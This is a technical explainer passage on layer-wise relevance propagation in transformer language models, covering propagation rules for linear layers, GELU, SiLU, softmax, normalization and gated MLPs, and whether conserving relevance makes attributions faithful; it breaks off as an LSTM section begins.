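# Layer-wise relevance propagation through transformer nonlinearities, and whether conserving relevance makes attributions faithful

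## Gradients, relevance and the parts of a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as the score of a candidate next word. It works backward from that number through the calculation, one operation at a time, dividing it among the inputs. The result is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input or internal component contributed to the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the attribution forms a heatmap over the image.

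Researchers have since extended LRP to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, where the inputs are pieces of text. This requires choices, because LRP needs a formula for dividing the score at every kind of operation, and several kinds of operation in a transformer have more than one sensible formula.

### What a transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. For example, a small model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has 24 blocks, 1,024 numbers per token and 360 million parameters.

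Each block holds an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Sums are easy to attribute because their terms are already separate, and most of the difficulty comes from the computations between the additions.

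Attention moves information from one token position to another. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d$, and applies the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

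$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Another matrix maps $o_i$ back into the residual stream. A layer runs several such units, called heads, in parallel (16 in the 360-million-parameter model) and adds their outputs. The model computes the attention weight $a_{ij}$ from the input text rather than storing it as a fixed parameter. It computes $v_j$ from the same text, so every term in the sum is a product of two quantities that depend on the input.

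The MLP handles each token position on its own. In the plain version a linear layer expands the vector, an activation function transforms each of the resulting numbers separately, and a second linear layer shrinks the vector back to its old size. A linear layer is just a set of weighted sums, each with an optional constant, the bias. The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Transformers mostly use smooth relatives of it:

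$$\text{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both functions stay close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative. Many recent models, including the small one above, use a gated MLP instead:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\,]$$

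The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. One branch scales the other, so this is again a product of two quantities computed from the input.

Modern models also rescale the vector before each attention layer and each MLP. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm instead. It skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In both cases the divisor depends on every entry, so changing one entry changes every output.

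After the last block, a final normalization and one more matrix convert the last token's vector into logits, the model's raw scores for candidate next tokens. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. Attributions usually explain a single logit, but the difference between two logits is sometimes more informative. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) study why a model prefers a singular verb to a plural one, or the reverse, by explaining the logit of the preferred form minus the logit of the other.

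### Why not just use the gradient?

The attribution that needs the least computation is the raw gradient, the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of the output $f$ with respect to each input number $x_i$. Software for training networks computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass. A token's vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, so their derivatives must be combined into one score per token. Arras and colleagues tried the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares. Both discard the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the logit.

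Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each input value by its derivative and, for a token, adds up the products:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models. If $f=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the coefficient $w_i$, and the product $w_i x_i$ is what $x_i$ adds to the output. Practitioners have long used these products to interpret linear models, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks too.

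They also give an example of how gradient times input fails. The function $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1 and $x$ is the only input.

The problem also occurs in smooth functions, which lack ReLU's corner. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that an input can change the prediction a great deal and still have a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat. For example, the output of $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034. Gradient times input therefore attributes to $x$ only about 3% of the change it produced. This is called saturation, meaning that the input has already had most of its effect and increasing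 it further changes the output very little.

In many parts of a transformer, the gradient can be close to zero even when the input has a large effect on the result. If an attention head puts a weight of 0.99 on one token, the derivative of that weight with respect to its own score is $0.99\times 0.01$, or about 0.01, even though that score is why the head attends to the token. GELU and SiLU are also nearly flat for large negative inputs.

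The derivative still correctly gives the effect of a very small change to the input, which is sometimes what one wants to know. But the slope of a function at a point does not determine its value there, as Bach and colleagues pointed out when they argued against using local gradients to explain a classifier's score. For text, asking about very small changes also seems a bit artificial, since a writer replaces whole words and cannot move one word 1% of the way toward another.

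### Relevance, and the rule for linear layers

LRP tries to account for the output value itself. It starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its value, which is the logit in a language model. It then moves back one operation and divides that relevance among the operation's inputs. A neuron that fed several later neurons receives a share from each, and its relevance is their sum. This repeats back to the token vectors, where adding up the relevance of each vector's entries gives one score per token. The score is positive if the token pushed the logit up and negative if it pushed the logit down. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass, much like computing a gradient.

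A propagation rule is the formula that divides an operation's relevance among its inputs. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints rather than by a single correct rule for each operation. The main constraint is conservation, which says that total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. They noted that different algorithms can meet these constraints and produce different results.

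For linear layers they proposed sharing relevance in proportion to each input's term in the weighted sum. Write $z_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}+b_j$ for neuron $j$, with weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$, and let $R_j$ be the relevance that has arrived at it. The epsilon rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero.

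Consider a neuron with inputs $x_1=2$ and $x_2=-1$, weights 3 and 2, and a bias of 1. The inputs contribute $2\times3=6$ and $-1\times2=-2$, so with the bias the sum is $z=5$. Suppose the relevance arriving at the neuron is also 5, and set $\varepsilon$ to zero for now. The first input gets $\tfrac{6}{5}\times5=6$ and the second gets $\tfrac{-2}{5}\times5=-2$. The first input gets more than the neuron's total relevance because the second input's contribution is negative. Together the inputs get 4. The remaining $\tfrac{1}{5}\times5=1$ goes to the bias and stops there, because the bias has no inputs. If the neuron counted against the output, with a relevance of $-5$, the signs would flip, giving $-6$ to the first input, 2 to the second and $-1$ to the bias.

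What to do with the bias's share is a choice. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, list the options, which come out as follows for this neuron:

| Treatment of the bias | First input | Second input | Bias | Total on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share | 6 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| The inputs split its share equally | 6.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| The rule leaves the bias out of the sum | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 5 |

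Achtibat and colleagues treat a bias as one more input with a constant value of 1, so they count relevance that stays on it as preserved. The issue hardly arises for Llama-style models, because their linear layers have no biases, but GPT-2 and BERT have them.

The stabilizer absorbs relevance as well. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, which is far larger than the values used in practice, the denominator in the example becomes 5.5. The inputs then get about 5.45 and −1.82, the bias gets 0.91, and $\varepsilon$ absorbs the remaining 0.45. This loss brings no benefit here, but the stabilizer helps when the terms nearly cancel. Suppose the second input's term is −6.9 instead of −2, so that $z=0.1$, and the same relevance of 5 arrives. Without a stabilizer, the two inputs receive 300 and −345. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, they receive 50 and −57.5, which are still large but much smaller in magnitude.

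Some other rules for linear layers suit image models better. Achtibat and colleagues use one that favors positive contributions to suppress noise in vision transformers, but they saw no such noise in language models, so they keep the epsilon rule there. Arras and colleagues also use the epsilon rule, which is close to a default for language models.

### Where the rules part ways

On a linear layer, the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$ gives the same result as gradient times input. In the example, the derivative of $z$ with respect to the first input is 3 and the input is 2, so both methods give 6. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes from earlier work that LRP without a stabilizer also reduces to gradient times input in networks of linear layers and ReLUs. So any advantage LRP has over gradient times input in a transformer must come from how it treats the other operations: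 GELU and SiLU, the products in attention and gated MLPs, the softmax, and normalization.

Methods differ in how they divide relevance between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 2, carries a relevance of 2. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weight as a constant, as if it were a trained parameter, so the value receives both units and the query and key receive none. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) gives one unit to the value and one to the attention weight, then propagates the weight's unit through the softmax to the query and key. AttnLRP can therefore credit a token for helping determine where a head attended as well as for the content it supplied, whereas the method of Ali and colleagues credits only the content. As a result, the two methods can rank tokens differently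 for the same model and logit.

Sarpong and Commey write that "[t]here is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Researchers working on language models have mostly settled on the same assumption for linear layers, but not for nonlinear operations, where the choice of assumption changes the explanation. A user who wants to know which tokens the model relied on therefore needs some reason to trust one set of rules over another.

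## Conservation of relevance, and where gradient times input breaks it

The global form of conservation concerns only the two ends of the calculation. It requires the scores on the inputs to add up to the output:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

Some papers use "completeness" or "efficiency" for the requirement that the input scores sum to the logit. Bach and colleagues also required the total to stay the same at every layer on the way back. Ali and colleagues apply this layer-wise requirement to each component separately, so an attention head or a normalization layer must pass exactly as much relevance to its inputs as it receives. If every component conserves relevance, the input scores sum to the logit. The scores can also reach that total when some components don't conserve relevance, because a surplus in one layer can cancel a loss in another, or because someone rescaled the finished scores.

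*RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to find the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, gives the usual reason for wanting conservation, which is that it prevents relevance from being lost or created during the backward pass. Conservation also gives the scores a scale. If the logit is 12, a token with a relevance of 3 accounts for a quarter of the total.

Even global conservation depends on what counts as an input. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each token's vector before the first block, and this addition splits relevance between the two. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that the scores on the token vectors alone therefore do not sum to the output, because the position vectors receive the rest. Ali and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the combined vector as the input.

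The total is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so two models with identical predictions can have different logits for the same word. LXT's *Quickstart*, the guide to a software library for AttnLRP, warns that GPT-2 produces mostly negative logits and that its heatmaps can have flipped signs, especially for short prompts. The guide suggests explaining the chosen logit minus roughly the average of the others, which largely removes the constant.

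### What to do with the bias

When a bias absorbs some of the relevance, the scores on the inputs no longer sum to the output. Whether this violates conservation depends partly on how the bias's share is counted. Achtibat and colleagues, following Bach and colleagues, treat the bias as another input, so its share stays in the total. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead describes relevance as conserved except for the share that biases and stabilizers absorb.

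Both ways of making the inputs carry the full total can go wrong. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −2 to a neuron, the bias contributes 3, and the relevance arriving at the neuron equals their sum, 2. If the bias keeps its share, the inputs receive 1 and −2. If the rule leaves the bias out, it divides by −1 instead of 2, and the inputs receive −2 and 4. These scores add up to 2, but each has the opposite sign to its input's contribution. Achtibat and colleagues warn of such sign flips.

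Splitting the bias's share of relevance equally among the inputs causes a different problem, because inputs whose value is zero also receive some. In the layer below, the epsilon rule divides that relevance by zero plus a tiny stabilizer, which produces a huge value. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated this at the softmax, which has no bias parameter but outputs $1/N$ when all $N$ of its inputs are zero. They treat this output as a kind of hidden bias. On a question about how high a 1922 expedition had climbed on Mount Everest, the equal split gave token relevances as large as about $\pm 10^{15}$ and a heatmap that looked like random noise. When the bias's share was left at the softmax instead of being passed to the inputs, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

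Letting biases absorb relevance is numerically safer, but it can leave the inputs with very little. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that any ReLU network with biases $b_k$ satisfies

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_k b_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

Gradient times input conserves relevance exactly in a ReLU network if the biases count as inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret apply this to the saturated function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$. The outer bias receives the entire output of 1, so relevance is conserved, but the only input still scores zero. They conclude that one cannot simply ignore the biases of a deep network, and propose showing bias scores next to input scores.

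They also extend the formula to other nonlinearities by calling the part of the output that derivative times input doesn't account for an "implicit bias". In practical image networks, they found that implicit biases, such as those from the running averages stored in some normalization layers, were often much larger than the explicit ones. Under this definition, gradient times input conserves relevance on every network, because any shortfall counts as a bias. Conservation can therefore rule out a method only if there is a limit on what counts as a bias. Achtibat and colleagues set that limit by the operation's output when its inputs are zero. A product or an RMSNorm then outputs zero, so they want its inputs to receive all the relevance. A softmax outputs nonzero values, so they allow it to keep some.

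### Gradient times input as a propagation rule

One can apply gradient times input at every layer, not only to the model's inputs. For an operation with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, the relevance of each input or output is its value times the derivative of $f$ with respect to it. By the chain rule, $\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j J_{ji} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$, where $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$.

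Ali and colleagues multiply this sum by $x_i$ and write the derivative with respect to $y_j$ as $R(y_j)/y_j$. This turns gradient times input into an LRP rule, with $0/0$ counted as zero:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,J_{ji}}{y_j}\,R(y_j)$$

For a linear layer $J_{ji}$ is the weight $w_{ij}$, which gives back the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$. Every other operation gets a rule too, one that follows from its derivative and that nobody designed to conserve anything. To test it, add up the relevance of all the inputs:

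$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\sum_j \kappa_j\,R(y_j),\qquad \kappa_j=\frac{1}{y_j}\sum_i x_i\,J_{ji}$$

The operation multiplies the relevance arriving at output $j$ by the factor $\kappa_j$. If $\kappa_j = 1$ for every output, the operation conserves relevance.

A theorem of Euler's often gives this factor without any need to work out the derivatives. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$. Differentiating $f(\alpha x)=\alpha^k f(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and then setting $\alpha=1$ gives

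$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x)$$

so $\kappa_j$ is simply the degree. *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) applies the theorem to ReLU networks without biases, which have degree 1. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* uses the same property for any degree of at least 1. It shows that dividing gradient times input by $k$ gives the same scores as integrated gradients, a costlier method that averages the gradient along a straight path, here starting from an all-zero input.

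The operations in a transformer come out as follows, where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $s_j$ is the softmax's $j$-th output:

| Operation | One line of algebra | Factor on arriving relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without bias | $W(\alpha x)=\alpha Wx$ | 1 |
| ReLU | $\text{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ | 1 |
| Product of two inputs | $(\alpha a)(\alpha b)=\alpha^2ab$ | 2 |
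| Normalization without its stabilizer | $\alpha x/\text{rms}(\alpha x)=x/\text{rms}(x)$ | 0 |
| GELU | $z\,\text{GELU}'(z)=\text{GELU}(z)+z^2\varphi(z)$ | varies with $z$ |
| Softmax | $\sum_i x_i\,\partial s_j/\partial x_i=s_j\,(x_j-\sum_i s_ix_i)$ | varies, can be negative |

A chain of degree-one operations also has degree one, so gradient times input conserves relevance from the output of a ReLU network without biases back to its inputs. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* recommends building networks this way, having found that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Conservation starts to break with the operations that transformers add.

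At a product, gradient times input credits each factor with the whole result. If $a=1$ and $b=2$, both receive 2, for a total of 4. Achtibat and colleagues show that, in general, the relevance assigned to the $N$ inputs of a product sums to $N$ times the output. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) reports the same "spurious doubling" at the gates of Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. A transformer's gated MLP contains the same kind of product.

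Rescaling the final scores does not fix this. Suppose the output is $u+ab$, with $u=2$ and the same $a$ and $b$, so that $f=4$. Gradient times input assigns 2 to each of the three inputs, for a total of 6. Shrinking all three by a third restores the total of 4 but leaves $u$ with 1.33, although it contributed 2. A transformer block has the same structure, since it adds the output of a gated MLP to the residual stream. Only the relevance that goes back through the MLP is doubled at the gate. This is a good reason to prefer the layer-wise form of conservation, because checking the total at each layer shows where the error arises.

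Gradient times input loses nearly all of the total relevance at a normalization layer. The fraction that remains is slightly above zero because the layer adds a small stabilizer $\epsilon$ to the variance. Ali and colleagues derive this fraction for LayerNorm as $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\text{Var}[x])$, which is about one millionth for a typical stabilizer of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1. Individual entries can still have large scores that cancel in the sum, so the heatmap need not look empty.

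The softmax has no fixed degree, since doubling all the scores makes its output more concentrated. Gradient times input multiplies the relevance at each token's attention weight by that token's score minus the weighted average score. If the token's score is below that average, the relevance changes sign when it is propagated back to the scores.

Across a whole model, the left side of Euler's formula, which is the sum of gradient times input, equals the derivative of $f(\alpha x)$ at $\alpha=1$. This is the rate at which the logit changes when every embedding grows in proportion. The rate is a fixed multiple of the logit in a homogeneous network, but not in a transformer. If the model normalizes the vector before each layer, larger embeddings barely change what the first attention layer computes. They mainly make the original embedding outweigh the updates that later layers add to it, which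 could raise or lower the logit.

### Comparing the sums with the outputs

Ali and colleagues tested conservation on two trained models. One classified SST-2 movie reviews as positive or negative, with 81.3% test accuracy. The other, a two-layer graph transformer, recognized handwritten digits from MNIST with 97.2% accuracy. Its input was a graph with one node per image patch. For each example, they plotted the model's output score against the sum of the relevance scores of the inputs, once for gradient times input and once for CP-LRP, their LRP variant, which treats the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants. If a method conserves relevance, every point lies on the diagonal.

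The CP-LRP sums followed the outputs much more closely on both models. With gradient times input on MNIST, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, so a higher score for the digit tended to go with a lower sum. Ali and colleagues call this a major problem for reading gradient times input as a division of the output among the inputs. This pattern would be expected if enlarging all the embeddings lowered the score most where the score was high.

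Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the same comparison on a Mamba-style image classifier and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on SST-2. Gradient times input again severely violated conservation, and their modified rules mostly restored it.

Both groups attribute the remaining gap to biases. Ali and colleagues changed the rules only for attention and LayerNorm and used the ordinary derivative everywhere else, so any GELU in the MLPs would also have created or destroyed relevance, which may have contributed to the gap in their experiments.

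Attributions with the wrong total can still rank inputs well. Ali and colleagues also started from an empty graph, added the image patches back in order of attributed relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct digit's probability. Gradient times input scored 0.942 and CP-LRP 0.948, against 0.324 for a random order. The two methods were about equally good at finding the patches that mattered, even though the sums on this model were almost anticorrelated with the output. The gap was wider on SST-2, where gradient times input scored 0.847 and CP-LRP 0.908.

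### Freezing, or how to get LRP from an ordinary backward pass

Ali and colleagues could implement their rules without programming each one separately, because libraries such as PyTorch can treat an intermediate result as a constant. PyTorch's `detach()` keeps the result's value in the forward pass but stops derivatives from flowing back through it. Treating the right part of an operation as a constant makes the rest homogeneous of degree one, so gradient times input conserves relevance.

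GELU, for example, is $z$ multiplied by $\Phi(z)$, so freezing $\Phi(z)$ makes its derivative that of multiplication by a constant. Freezing the divisor does the same for normalization. A product can be handled in two ways. Freezing the attention weight gives the CP-LRP rule. Freezing half of the product gives AttnLRP's half rule, which splits relevance equally between the two inputs. It halves both derivatives, so the inputs' total relevance equals the product's relevance instead of twice that amount. Both rules conserve relevance, so conservation alone is not a reason to prefer either.

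The whole procedure fits in a few lines, where `const` stands for `detach()`:

```
gelu(z)       = z * const(Phi(z))
layernorm(x)  = scale * (x - mean(x)) / const(std(x)) + shift
product(a, b) = 0.5*a*b + const(0.5*a*b)     # half rule (AttnLRP)
              # or const(a)*b                # a = attention weight (CP-LRP)

x     = embeddings(tokens)
logit = model(x)[chosen_token]               # same value as before
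g     = gradient of logit with respect to x  # one backward pass
relevance[t] = sum over entries of x[t] * g[t]
```

Arras and colleagues extended this approach from CP-LRP to AttnLRP and proved, operation by operation, that it gives the same scores as the explicit rules. The proof for an activation function $y=g(z)$ is short. Replace the function by $z\cdot c$, where $c$ is the frozen value of $g(z)/z$. The output is unchanged and the derivative is now $c$, so

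$$R(z)=z\cdot c\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}=y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}=R(y)$$

which is the identity rule: all the relevance passes to the single input. The ratio is undefined at $z=0$, but GELU and SiLU output zero there, so there is no relevance to pass on. AttnLRP's rule for the softmax turns out to be plain gradient times input, so that operation needs no change at all.

On linear layers, the explicit epsilon rule divides by the neuron's value, so it needs a stabilizer $\varepsilon$, which absorbs a small amount of relevance. The gradient version avoids this loss because it doesn't divide.

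Skipping these divisions also saves time. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* explains that in an MLP, each explicit rule multiplies by an operation's input, and the rule for the layer below then divides by that same number. Most of these steps cancel, leaving an ordinary gradient with a different slope at the activation function, multiplied once by the input at the end.

Arras and colleagues timed their gradient-based version of AttnLRP against LXT's explicit rules on 1,000 sentences, using two types of GPU. The median speedup was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. The gradient version has since become LXT's default recommendation, and LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* now presents the explicit rules as a slower option for learning and debugging. CP-LRP can be faster than unmodified gradient times input, because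 the backward pass skips the frozen parts. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per SST-2 example for CP-LRP and 0.017 for gradient times input.

Arras and colleagues also suggest checking an implementation by setting every bias in the model to zero, after which the token scores should sum exactly to the new logit. This works directly for CP-LRP. With AttnLRP, the softmax still absorbs some relevance, so even a correct implementation's scores will generally not sum to the logit unless one freezes the attention weights for the test.

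## Rules for GELU, SiLU and gated MLP layers

The linear layers of an MLP use the epsilon rule. The activation function and, in newer models, the gate need separate rules. The activation function has only one input, so the only way to conserve relevance is the identity rule, which passes all the relevance to that input.

### What the identity rule changes at a GELU

GELU is the product $z\,\Phi(z)$, so its derivative has two terms:

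$$\text{GELU}'(z)=\Phi(z)+z\,\varphi(z)$$

The identity rule, which is the same as freezing $\Phi(z)$, keeps only the first term. The second term comes from the effect of $z$ on $\Phi(z)$, and under gradient times input it adds $z^2\varphi(z)$ to the score.

The table compares the two when the GELU's output is itself the quantity to explain:

| $z$ | Identity multiplier $\Phi(z)$ | Derivative | Output, and identity-rule score | Gradient times input |
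|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.023 | −0.085 | −0.046 | +0.170 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.083 | −0.159 | +0.083 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 1.085 | 1.954 | 2.170 |

The excess $z^2\varphi(z)$ is never negative. It peaks at about 0.29 near $z=\pm1.4$ and then decays toward zero, so the two methods almost agree on a strongly active neuron. They disagree most for negative inputs. GELU reaches its minimum, −0.17, at about $z=-0.75$. To the left of that point it rises back toward zero, so its slope is negative and gradient times input has the opposite sign to the output.

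SiLU behaves like GELU, with the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ in place of $\Phi(z)$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive the excess as $z^2\sigma'(z)$ and remove it by freezing $\sigma(z)$. The excess peaks at about 0.44 near $z=\pm2.4$, and it is larger than GELU's and extends over a wider range of inputs.

A small network shows how the choice affects the inputs. Let $z=3a-2b$ with $a=1$ and $b=2$, and let the output be $\text{GELU}(z)$. The two terms are 3 and −4, so $z=-1$ and the output is −0.159. Each method multiplies both terms by its own factor from the table:

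| | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | 0.476 | −0.635 | −0.159 |
| Gradient times input | −0.250 | +0.333 | +0.083 |

The identity scores sum to the output, but the gradient scores sum to a number with the wrong sign. Each input's gradient score also has the opposite sign to its identity score.

Both columns of scores correctly describe the function, but they use different slopes. Gradient times input uses the slope at $z=-1$, where the curve falls, so $a$ gets a negative score because a slightly larger $a$ would lower the output. The identity multiplier $\Phi(z)$ is the average slope of the curve between 0 and $z$, which DeepLIFT also uses when its reference input makes $z$ zero. Since $\Phi(z)$ is always positive, the identity rule keeps the signs of the terms in the weighted sum. Under this rule $a$ gets a positive score because it raised $z$, even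 though raising $z$ a little further would lower the output. Deleting each input in turn gives a third pair of scores, so summing to the output does not by itself make the identity scores correct.

The rule also does not correct one kind of saturation. At $z=-5$ the multiplier $\Phi(z)$ is about 0.0000003, so with either method almost no relevance passes through the neuron, even to an input that switched it off.

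Ali and colleagues did not use the identity rule in their experiments. According to Arras and colleagues, Eberle and colleagues were the first to apply LRP rules to a complete transformer, in 2023.

### Why the function should pass through zero

At the softmax, the epsilon rule produced huge scores because it divided relevance by zero. Achtibat and colleagues explain that the identity rule can run into the same problem when a function gives a nonzero output for an input of zero.

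For GELU and SiLU, the multiplier $g(z)/z$ stays finite near $z=0$ because both functions pass through the origin. It approaches 0.5 as $z$ approaches zero. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at $z=0$, so its multiplier is about $0.5/z$ near zero and grows without limit.

The same small network illustrates the difference. Keep $a=1$ and set $b=1.49$, so that $z=0.02$, then raise $b$ slightly to 1.51, so that $z=-0.02$:

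| Output function | $b$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 1.49 | 1.52 | −1.51 | 0.01 |
| GELU | 1.51 | 1.48 | −1.49 | −0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 1.49 | 75.75 | −75.25 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 1.51 | −74.25 | 74.75 | 0.50 |

For the sigmoid, the scores are about 150 times the output, and changing $b$ by 0.02 reverses both signs. The scores still sum to the output in every row, so checking the totals would not reveal the problem.

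One repair is to treat the sigmoid's value at zero, 0.5, as a bias. The bias absorbs its share of the relevance, and only the remainder, $\sigma(z)-0.5$, passes relevance to $z$. In the third row of the table, $a$ would then get 0.75 and $b$ would get −0.745. Achtibat and colleagues treat the softmax in the same way. Another option is to send no relevance into the sigmoid, as the first successful rule for gates did.

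### Three ways to divide relevance at a gate

Each entry of a gated MLP's hidden layer is a product, $y=\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is an entry of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $u$ is the matching entry of $W_{\text{up}}x$. GELU is also the product of two factors, $z$ and $\Phi(z)$, but both depend only on $z$, so $z$ receives all the relevance however one splits it between them. In a gated MLP, the factors come from two different weighted sums, so the split determines how much relevance $g$ and $u$ each receive.

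Take $g=1$ and $u=2$. SiLU(1) is 0.731, so the product is 1.462:

| Treatment | Relevance of $g$ | Relevance of $u$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 |
| Identity rule at the SiLU, ordinary derivative at the product | 1.462 | 1.462 | 2.924 |
| Frozen gate | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| Half rule, with the identity rule at the SiLU | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |

With the raw gradient, the total relevance is 2.27 times the output in this example. This factor depends on $g$ and approaches 2 as $g$ becomes large. At $g=-2$, the two scores partly cancel and sum to only about a quarter of the output. The factor is exactly 2 when the identity rule replaces the derivative of the SiLU, which is the case Rezaei Jafari and colleagues analyze.

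Conservation fixes only the sum of the two shares, so freezing $u$ and giving all the relevance to $g$ would also satisfy it, as would a 90% to 10% split.

If the linear layers have no biases, the choice between freezing the gate and using the half rule affects token scores only after the relevance has passed back through attention. Both branches of the MLP read the same token's vector, so the total relevance at that position is the same under either rule, but the rules distribute it differently among the vector's entries. Suppose an earlier attention layer copied information from the word "not" into the entries that determine $g$, while the entries that determine $u$ came from the word "good". Freezing the gate sends all the relevance back to "good", while the half rule sends half of it to "not".

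Achtibat and colleagues derive the half rule in two ways. The first linearizes the product $ab$ at the current input. Each factor then gets the full $ab$, as with the raw gradient, and a constant of $-ab$ is left over. Splitting this constant equally between the factors leaves each with $ab/2$.

Their other derivation uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a result among players by adding them in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes on joining. Here the players are the factors of the product, and a missing factor counts as zero. With two factors, the first to join contributes nothing because the product is still zero, and the second contributes the whole product. Each factor joins second in half of the orders, so each gets half. With $N$ factors, the same argument gives each $1/N$.

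The equal split depends on setting a missing factor to zero. Suppose a gate of 3 multiplies a signal of 2, and a missing gate counts as 1, which leaves the signal unchanged, while a missing signal still counts as 0. If the gate is added last, it raises the product from 2 to 6, and if it is added first, it contributes nothing, so its average contribution is 2. The signal's average contribution is 4. Anyone who thinks of a gate as a volume control might prefer this division.

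The split also depends on what counts as a factor. If $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$ is written as a product of three factors, $g$, $\sigma(g)$ and $u$, an equal split gives two thirds of the relevance to $g$, since two of the factors depend on it, and one third to $u$. Treating $g$ and $u$ as the players removes the ambiguity, because the product is zero whenever either of them is zero, and each again gets half. But this is an additional choice that conservation doesn't require.

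### Gates in LSTMs

Researchers first faced this choice with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network widely used for language before transformers. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and stores information in memory cells. Gates control what enters and leaves each cell. Each gate is a sigmoid, with a value between 0 and 1, that multiplies a signal, usually a tanh.

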